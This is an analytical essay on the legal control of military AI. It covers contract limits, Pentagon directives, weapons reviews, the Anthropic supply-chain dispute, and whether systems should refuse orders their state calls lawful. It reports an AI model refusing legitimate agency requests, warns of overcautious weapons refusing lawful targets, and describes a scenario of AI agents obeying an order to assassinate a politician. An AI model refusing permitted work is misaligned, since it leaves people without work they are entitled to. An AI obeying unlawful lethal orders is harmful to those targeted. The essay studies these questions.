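*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), an analysis from the AI company Answer.AI, argues that the published wording does not fix the law at a particular date. A "freezing clause", which appears mainly in international investment agreements, can do this, but the published text has none. Howard and Versweyveld argue that "lawful purposes" therefore means whatever the law permits when the department uses the system. They interpret the sentence about the 2023 directive as a description of existing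 policy, not a promise to keep to it.

The court cases cited for this argument support only part of it. In 1871 an American railway promised a couple free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, making it illegal to keep the promise, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the railway no longer had to honour it. If Congress instead permitted more autonomous weapons, the department could obey the new law and still keep a promise not to use OpenAI's models in them.

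Howard and Versweyveld also rely on *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings institutions had agreed to comply with "applicable" regulations. The Supreme Court held that the word covered future regulations too, but it held the government liable for breaking its promises to the institutions. A government therefore can't give up its power to legislate by contract, but it can promise to use a product more narrowly than the law allows and pay if it breaks the promise. The case weakens Howard and Versweyveld's doubt that a freezing clause would be enforceable, at least for a clause that limits only what the customer does with the product.

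Their argument from the contract's wording is stronger. The contract dates the directive only in the sentence about testing, which weakens any reply OpenAI could make that parties who cite a date mean that edition. The limit on autonomous weapons depends on undated "Department policy", which the department writes itself. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI made the same point, and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed that the contract permits any lawful use. Even if the contract did fix the 2023 edition, it would protect less than OpenAI suggests, because that edition allows weapons that choose their own targets if senior officials approve them.

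On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. The amendment names the forbidden conduct, so the limit does not depend entirely on the law, although it too begins with a reference to "applicable laws". The announcement did not change the clause on autonomous weapons.

OpenAI also relies on technical control. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, and it runs the safety software around them. That software could block a use even after a policy change permitted it. In June, however, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.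 If the Pentagon applied this directive to OpenAI's safety software, the company could lose its main protection against a looser policy.

### How a Pentagon policy changes

The first edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was set to expire on 21 November 2022. The end of that ten-year term prompted a revision, according to Lawfare, and the new edition took effect in January 2023. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but according to Breaking Defense it set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the policy had not changed radically.

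The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

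The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch notes that no weapon had needed the review by 2019. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that after the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large a change has to be before the department calls it substantial.

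A deputy defence secretary signed each edition, and neither needed a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Trump's memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could radically change American policy. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition at the Pentagon, was less worried, telling NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons.

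Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* made a narrower request for a clearer definition of the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. Its example is a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the scattered tanks still count as the chosen group, the swarm can attack them one by one without counting as an autonomous weapon, and so avoids the senior review that autonomous weapons require. Editing a definition could therefore change what a weapon may do without changing any rule about targets.

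The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the department does not appear to have published a new edition by early December. Some of the policy may stay secret, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

People have described the existing policy in conflicting ways. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* says that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed the directive's requirement of human judgement. That is doubtful, because the president ordered an update of the directive five months later, which implies that it was still in force. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", but the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human intervention. Engineers who encode "department policy" should therefore work from a dated text rather than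 an official's description of it.

### What Congress might put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

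Senator Mark Kelly contributed a defence bill provision on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, and no defence secretary could drop these duties by signing a new directive.

The Senate text would still require systems to comply with international law, rules of engagement and "Department of Defense policy", and the department can change its policy and its rules of engagement. The bill also does not define appropriate human judgement. None of the provisions that Liang describes specifies a reading of Article 52, so the department could switch a system from rule set A, which does not count an object's revenue, to rule set B, which does, without breaking the statute.

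On 5 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version that mainly tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. The bill was apparently still pending on 6 October, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The watchdog group POGO has described it as almost done, but Congress does not appear to have enacted it by early December.

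The Pentagon is also preparing to act without new legislation. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs authority from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to a memo of 30 November, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. The memo concerns the command's powers, not the law of targeting, but it suggests that the department would not wait for Congress to act.

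### Whether a changed rule needs a new weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention modifications, but the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews says the duty extends to weapons a state modifies after an earlier review. Article 36 does not bind the United States, but its 2023 directive requires a legal review whenever the armed forces modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Few states publish their reviews, so it is hard to know how many would treat a software change as a modification.

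For an ordinary bomb, lawyers review the weapon and leave the choice of target to the commander, so adding a refinery to the target list does not require a new review. An autonomous weapon is different because its encoded rules help determine what it strikes. If a state replaced rules that barred attacks on export terminals with rules that allowed them, the hardware would be the same, but the earlier review would no longer establish whether the weapon's use was lawful. The state should therefore carry out a new review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

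The American directive probably leads to the same result, because the weapon's intended targets would differ substantially from those the officials approved. Going back from B to A would need no new senior approval, because the weapon would stay within the approved range. A small numerical change is harder to classify. An engineer might lower the confidence required for an attack from 95% to 93%, then make a similar cut every month. Under the directive, the baseline is the weapon that officials approved, not last month's version, so a series of small changes should eventually trigger a review if someone tracks the total change.

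Planning software may escape review entirely. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a language model that drafts strike plans does not normally count as one. A rule change that affects every planned air strike could therefore receive less legal scrutiny than a new fuse for one missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. A state could also treat a new way of choosing targets as a "method of warfare", which Article 36 already covers.

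A full review of every software update would be too slow. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, assume that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. Reviewers could keep a fixed set of cases, including the oil terminal and its variant, and run them after each update. Lawyers would then need to examine only the answers that had changed. But they would judge those answers by their own government's reading of the law, so a weapons review can show that a system's reading has changed, not that the new reading is wrong.

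### Ways to control a change

Two example rule changes help to compare the possible controls. In the first, an engineer has written a rule that an object is a military objective only if more than half its output goes to the armed forces. Article 52 sets no such minimum, so the rule wrongly stops the system from planning an attack on the original terminal, which sends a tenth of its oil to army depots. Deleting the rule corrects an honest mistake but also permits more attacks.

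In the other case, the system applies rule set A and refuses to plan an attack on the variant target, which supplies no oil to the army. The commander wants to attack that night and asks for the system to be switched to rule set B, which would be an opportunistic loosening of the rules.

| Control | Correcting the error | Loosening for one attack | Cost in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single commander's key | Takes minutes | Takes minutes, because the person who wants the attack approves the change | Little delay, but one careless or captured officer can change the rules |
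| Joint approval by an operator and a lawyer | Quick if both are available | The lawyer can refuse, unless a higher opinion binds him | No change is possible if either is out of contact |
| A logged legal justification | Needs a sentence or two | Goes ahead, but the commander must put his reading on record | Little delay, but the log needs protection |
| Notice to the legislature | Adds paperwork | Goes ahead, and legislators can object afterwards | A leak could reveal plans |
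| An expiry date | The error returns unless someone renews the correction | Lapses, perhaps after the attack | Renewals may fall due during a battle |
| Easier tightening than loosening | Slow, because it permits more attacks | Slow, because it needs higher approval | Troops may wait for a lawful attack |

Joint approval depends on the lawyer's independence. The lawyer would approve the correction, since neither main reading supports the "more than half" rule. He could refuse rule set B, but his refusal would not stand if the Office of Legal Counsel had endorsed those rules. None of the officials who approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 holds a legal post, although the department's general counsel coordinates the legal review.

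A log can help expose the motive for a rule change, though it cannot stop an attack. It should record the old and new rules, the legal reading behind each, who asked for the change and which refusal came before it. If new rules were installed an hour after the system refused an attack, an investigator would have reason to suspect that they were chosen to permit it. The log should be kept outside the commander's control. It would also need to include the full text of any secret legal opinion the commander relied on, because an investigator could not assess the opinion from its title alone.

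Notifying the legislature has a weak record in the United States. Some members of Congress have read the secret opinion on the boat strikes, and the strikes have continued. Legislators may also find it harder to learn about a change from a supplier. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work. According to Crowell & Moring, they must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. To be useful, a duty to notify legislators would therefore have to fall on the department itself. It should cover changes in how the law is read but not every software fix, or legislators would miss the important reports among the routine ones.

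An expiry date works better on policies than on single attacks. The 2012 directive's ten-year term led to a revision, but a commander who wants to strike one terminal needs the looser rule for only a night and could act before even a short term ended. A short term at least keeps an emergency measure from becoming permanent if nobody remembers to remove it. The designers must also specify which version of the rule returns when the term ends. A correction, however, should become permanent once lawyers have confirmed it.

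Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen, as rules of engagement usually are, give the best protection against the commander's request. The drawback is that an honest correction that loosens a rule would take as long to approve as rule set B, while the army's depots filled with fuel. A faster route could be open only when a lawyer outside the operation certifies that no recognised reading supports the old rule. The "more than half" rule could be replaced this way, but rule set A could not, because most expert groups support it.

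Tightening the rules can also do harm. An officer could stop a whole campaign by adding restrictions, which is one reason to limit his changes to his own forces, as Petraeus limited subordinates' additions to his directive in Afghanistan. Some updates both tighten and loosen the rules. For example, a new casualty model might start including deaths from a blackout but halve the estimate for people near the explosion. The simplest rule is to treat an update as a loosening if it allows any attack in the stored test cases that the old version blocked.

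No single control works well for both correcting errors and changing how the law is read, but several work together. A change of reading could require a lawyer's approval, a logged reason and an expiry date, with a faster route reserved for certified errors. An autonomous weapon in flight should accept an order to hold fire but not a looser rule, because an enemy who has broken into the link might have sent the signal. The drawback is that the weapon may pass up a lawful target.

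The same controls should apply to the supplier. A new version of a language model can weigh civilian deaths differently even if its instructions stay the same. The memorandum's requirement that the government approve material modifications is therefore useful if officials first test the model's legal answers.

A defence secretary who creates these controls by directive can remove them the same way. If Congress put them into a statute, repealing them would require new legislation, although the Office of Legal Counsel could still interpret the statute narrowly.

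## Limits set by AI companies

A supplier can try to restrict what a military does with an AI system by writing limits into the contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, did this in its contract with the Pentagon. The dispute that followed is the fullest test so far of how much authority such limits have.

### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

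In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February.

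The phrase "all lawful purposes" does not specify who decides what is lawful. In practice, a company that agrees to this term accepts the executive's reading of the law, along with any later change, unless the contract fixes the law as of the date of signing, as OpenAI said its own did.

### Two statutes and two courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A 2010 law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. A 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that these are separate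 legal powers. It had to challenge them in different courts because Congress sent disputes under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | 2010 law | Suspended the designation and the wider bans |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | 2018 law | Refused to suspend the designation |
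| 27 August | District court in California | 2010 law | Found the designation and the wider bans unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | 2018 law | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The March and April rulings were provisional. Lin's injunction restored the situation as it was before 27 February but left the department free to change suppliers. In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The court compared these harms to decide on a temporary order and did not rule on who should set limits. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, drew a broader lesson, saying that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, not to a tech company, as MeriTalk reported.

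### What the August order decided

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law did not apply to Anthropic, because it covers covert sabotage and not a company's open position on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors from doing any business with the company.

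She called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". She found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The company also could not see the department's requests to Claude, so it might never have known if an officer had used Claude in a way the policy forbade.

Lin did not decide whether a supplier should set limits on military use, or whether the two exclusions were wise. She had no reason to interpret humanitarian law, because neither side's case depended on it. She also did not rule on whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply a model without restrictions, since Hegseth had only threatened to invoke the Act.

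The judge said that the department may choose its own AI supplier, and her ruling allows it to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The order therefore protects a company from this kind of punishment for refusing a contract term, but it doesn't require the government to accept the company's terms.

### The September ruling and the appeal

The D.C. Circuit's decision, reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), gives a supplier much less protection. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive and that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training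 each new version, and that the department needs new versions.

The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law. They disagreed with her more directly about the department's motive. In their view, the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as deliberate, deceptive subversion rather than the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the defence secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words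 point to narrower threats.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to a system that refuses orders. If a developer trained a model to decline attacks on export terminals because most expert groups consider them unlawful, it would be shaping the product to deny the military a function, and good intentions would be no defence. A developer that added the same refusal at the department's request would be in a much safer position. On this reading of the 2018 law, a supplier needs the customer's agreement before it builds in a contested rule.

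On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

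### Three ways a company can limit a system

A company can refuse a category of use whether or not the law permits it. It can instead enforce its own reading of the law, or train a model whose default judgements reflect a reading that nobody chose. The Anthropic dispute was mainly about refusing categories of use.

Neither of the two exclusions in Anthropic's terms depended on how anyone reads Article 52. The terms would have barred the use of Claude to direct an autonomous weapon against a column of tanks, a lawful target under every reading, even if senior officials had approved the weapon under the Pentagon's directive. They would have allowed a planner to use Claude to draft an air strike on the oil terminal, even in the variant where the army receives no oil.

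A company that enforced its own reading of humanitarian law would refuse to help with the variant if its lawyers thought export revenue could not make the terminal a military objective. Anthropic did not ask for that power. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to the uses its contract excluded. This would have given Anthropic a say in individual operations, but only over its own contract terms and not over the law.

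Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Maduro. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the administrative record does not show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or about Claude's abilities. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

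The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model to reflect the company's moral judgements. Such a change could leave the military using a reading of humanitarian law it had not chosen. Lin found no reason to suspect secret changes, and noted that the department tests each version before using it.

A model can also refuse a legitimate task without anyone intending it to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A military planner asking about a refinery could meet the same kind of refusal. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so replacing Anthropic does not remove the problem. A contract for all lawful purposes does not remove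 it either, because it governs what the customer may do and not how the model interprets a request.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft went further than Anthropic by cutting off a military customer. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza.

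On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that its standard terms prohibited such use. To respect the customer's privacy, the company had not read the stored files. It relied instead on its own business records, which supported parts of the press reporting.

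Here too, Microsoft refused a category of use. It did not say that the surveillance broke humanitarian law or that any strike was unlawful, so it did not have to choose between readings of Articles 51 and 52.

Microsoft could enforce its terms because the unit's data was stored on its servers, but it acted only after journalists had uncovered the facts. In May 2025 it had announced that an earlier review had found no evidence that the ministry was breaking its terms. The effect on the unit may have been small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, and Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel.

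### The argument against company limits

The case against letting a supplier restrict lawful military use has three premises:

1. Elected officials answer to the public for how the country fights.
2. A vendor does not choose missions.
3. Armed forces must be able to rely on their equipment in combat.

Hegseth said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can dismiss Amodei. This lack of accountability is a strong objection to a company enforcing its own reading of Article 52, because its lawyers would overrule officials on a question of public law. It is a weaker objection to a company declining to sell for a certain purpose, since officials still decide how to fight and can buy from someone else. Accountability also depends on the public knowing what officials have decided,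 and the legal opinion behind the boat strikes is still secret.

Amodei accepted that vendors do not choose missions, and the disagreement was over whether his exclusions amounted to choosing them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This objection fits the arrangement Michael described, in which having to telephone the company for an exception would create a great deal of uncertainty, better than it fits the exclusions themselves. Commanders know about a fixed exclusion before they sign and can plan around it, so it creates little uncertainty.

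The readiness premise has the most practical support. Microsoft's decision shows that a supplier can withdraw services from a military at war. Anthropic could not have withdrawn a model already on the Pentagon's systems, but it could have declined to supply the next one. An army can reduce this risk by running models on its own computers, keeping a second supplier and requiring long notice before a service ends. The Pentagon's remedy also weakened readiness. Nine days after a meeting at which Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", the department ordered its removal within 180 days, while American forces were fighting Iran.

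Together these premises justify a defence department's refusal to buy a restricted product, but they do not show that the company was wrong to offer one. To justify treating the company as a security risk, the government also needs the premise that the company might interfere with the product. The two courts disagreed about how much evidence of that the law requires.

### The argument in favour of company limits

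The argument for allowing limits also has three premises:

1. Nobody has to sell a product for every possible use.
2. The maker knows what its system cannot do reliably.
3. The law has not caught up with what AI makes possible.

Companies are ordinarily free to refuse a sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. That freedom has limits in wartime, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act shows, and it is harder to defend when the supplier is hard to replace. But Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, which weakens any claim that it needed Anthropic's consent.

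Amodei told the department that his proposals on reliability came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. A company that has seen its model misidentify objects in thousands of tests has information a commander needs. Those failures are a good reason to keep the model out of an autonomous weapon until it improves, but they cannot justify a permanent ban. The department also tests models and might reasonably reach a different conclusion. Nor does technical knowledge give the company special insight into contested law. An engineer may know how often Claude mistakes a fuel tank for a water tank without knowing whether taxes on the fuel make the tank a military objective.

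Anthropic's main reason for the surveillance exclusion, as Amodei argued, was that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve in ways that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might combine scattered records that it may lawfully hold into a detailed account of someone's life, which would once have taken too many analysts. An "all lawful purposes" clause offers no protection against a practice that legislators have not yet considered. But a company that fills this gap is making public policy by contract. Its policy binds only its own customers, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI within hours of Anthropic's refusal.

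These premises make a good case for a company's right to refuse a category of use it names in advance, but a weak one for letting it decide, strike by strike, which reading of humanitarian law an army must follow.

### Leaving the limits to Congress

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. He argues that terms negotiated between a defence secretary and a chief executive lack democratic input and may not last. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief he filed in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic. The two positions are compatible, because the government can break the law in punishing a company even if that company's limits should never have been the main safeguard.

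A statute would meet several objections on both sides. Elected legislators would write it, and it would apply to every supplier, so a company would not lose a contract for respecting the limit. It could also specify which refusals suppliers may build into a model without becoming a supply-chain risk.

The proposal's weakness is that it depends on Congress, and no known provision of the pending defence bill settles which reading of Article 52 applies. Until Congress settles this, a contract for "all lawful purposes" would let the department use an AI model to plan an attack on the variant terminal whenever its own lawyers accepted lost export revenue as a military advantage.

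## Whether a system should hold its own reading against its state

Some lawyers argue that a military AI system should sometimes refuse to take part in an attack that its government has declared lawful. The system's "own reading" here means an interpretation that people built into it and that current officials cannot replace by issuing a new legal opinion.

### Four positions

Suppose a government's lawyers have approved an attack and a planner asks the system to prepare it. The designers could have given the system any of four rules:

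- Full deference: refuse only what the state's current reading forbids. If the reading changes, the refusals change with it.
- Deference above a floor: follow the state's current reading, but always refuse the acts on a short, fixed list of manifestly unlawful ones, such as killing prisoners. No legal opinion can shorten the list.
- Court prediction: refuse if a competent court would probably hold the attack unlawful, whatever the government's lawyers think.
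- Independent reading: refuse whatever a built-in interpretation forbids, even if the government and the courts both disagree. The designers may have written that interpretation in advance, or a model may work it out from treaties and other sources.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that comes close to full deference. It checks each act of an AI agent against the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment. Where no court has ruled, as on attacks against export revenue, the system would probably apply the government's own reading.

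Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a machine should refuse an order that seems manifestly unlawful, that otherwise breaches humanitarian law or the rules of engagement, or that merely seems immoral. A minimum rule against obeying manifestly unlawful orders settles the first case. When a breach of the law is less obvious, someone still has to decide whose reading determines whether the order is unlawful.

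### The case for deference

Supporters of deference can point to the state's legal responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. The engineers who built the software have no such responsibility, so it seems fair for the state to choose the reading.

But responsibility restrains a state only if someone else can decide whether it broke the law, and few courts can hear such a case. A government that judges its own attacks can interpret the law so that none of them is a violation. For example, it could announce that export revenue makes any oil terminal a military objective, and then conclude that it broke no law by attacking one.

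Another argument compares the system with a soldier, who has to act on plausible legal advice. *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, an opinion column in Deccan Herald, argues that a pilot ordered to drop a bomb should obey, because individual service members lack the information to judge such decisions for themselves, but that a platoon leader ordered to shoot a prisoner should refuse.

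American military law makes a similar distinction. *Reforming Military Obedience* (Nohle 2026) explains that courts presume orders are lawful, and that soldiers must disobey only those that are manifestly unlawful. Soldiers may consider the rules that protect human dignity but not, for example, the ban on wars of aggression. In one case the paper cites, a court-martial convicted Michael New, an Army medic who refused to wear United Nations insignia in 1995 because he thought his deployment was unlawful. A soldier who refused to help attack a refinery because he disagreed with the American reading of Article 52 would probably also be convicted.

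The comparison with soldiers supports deference less than it seems to. Protecting a soldier who reasonably relied on bad advice does not make the attack lawful, and software needs no such protection. Armies also demand obedience partly because frightened soldiers might otherwise invent legal reasons to avoid danger, a problem that does not arise with a targeting program.

The soldier's duty to obey could also change. Nohle wants soldiers to have a legal right to refuse orders they honestly and reasonably believe exceed the legal powers of whoever gave them. In response to the worry that this would weaken discipline, she cites research showing that people tend to obey too much, even without a legal duty. If a legislature adopted her proposal, the analogy with soldiers would begin to favour letting a system hold its own reading against its state's.

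The best argument for deference is that a machine also has no mandate to interpret the law. A company's own reading is weakened by the company's lack of accountability, and the same objection applies equally to a reading that a few engineers or a trained default put into a system. But the objection applies only to readings that lack public authority. If a legislature required military systems to refuse certain attacks, each refusal would carry out an elected body's decision. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called properly working machines "embodiments of law", and a system that defers to the executive also embodies law, in this case the executive's.

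A ratified treaty might also provide the mandate. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose AI agents that abide by the treaties their states have joined. But the text of a treaty does not settle which reading of Article 52 to apply, and Maas and Olasunkanmi have to ask separately how such agents should interpret treaties.

Finally, uniform conduct has value. If two neighbouring units use systems that apply different readings to the oil terminal, one unit may wait for a strike that the other's system will not plan. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) warns that an overcautious autonomous weapon could refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger the people relying on it. Yet an army could achieve uniformity without using the state's current reading, by loading the same floor or the same independent reading into every system it owns.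 Full deference may even make conduct less uniform over time, since a government could change its reading twice in one campaign.

### Orders that soldiers must refuse

The case for independence begins with crimes that no order can excuse. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, though it could reduce his sentence. The statute of the International Criminal Court allows superior orders as a defence to war crimes only if the accused had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The Red Cross's study of customary law lists a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. The argument is that if the state's approval cannot excuse a soldier, it should not settle what is lawful for a machine that takes over his work.

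Defenders of deference reply that the law does not require soldiers to settle contested doctrine either. The Nuremberg judges were also cautious about disputed practice. They found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare, but did not count those breaches in his sentence, partly because the British and Americans had fought in similar ways. The reply is sound, because the duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders supports a minimum set of rules that a system should keep whatever its state says, but gives little reason to let the system reject its government's view on whether earning export revenue can make an industry a lawful target.

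Another argument for independence is that obedient AI agents would replace people who might refuse orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and that any of them may decline. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her election opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have had a duty to disobey and might have feared prison if they obeyed.

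In 1968, American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, landed several times to help the villagers and challenged Calley's orders. An article in War on the Rocks raises the question of whether a drone flying in his place on a future battlefield could do the same.

Thompson was an exception, and other soldiers at My Lai did the killing. *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders* (Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey, 2025) discusses a more recent failure, in which American forces attacked a boat off Venezuela and then struck the survivors. Legal analysts called the second strike clearly unlawful, and the US *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of one that soldiers must refuse. A floor in the weapon's software might have stopped the second strike when the people involved did not,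 provided the software could recognise survivors.

People also resist in ways that fall short of disobedience. They ask questions, delay, call a lawyer, write memoranda or resign, over disputed orders as well as plainly criminal ones. The judge advocates who objected to harsh interrogation in 2003 left a useful record without disobeying anyone. A floor does not replace this kind of resistance, but a system could preserve part of it by following the state's reading on a disputed question while telling the planner that most expert groups disagree, and by storing that warning where the commander cannot delete it.

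### Law-following AI and disputed law

O'Keefe and colleagues offer the fullest proposal for AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. They want AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws and serve their users only within those limits. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the full rights of a person, and a government would have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it.

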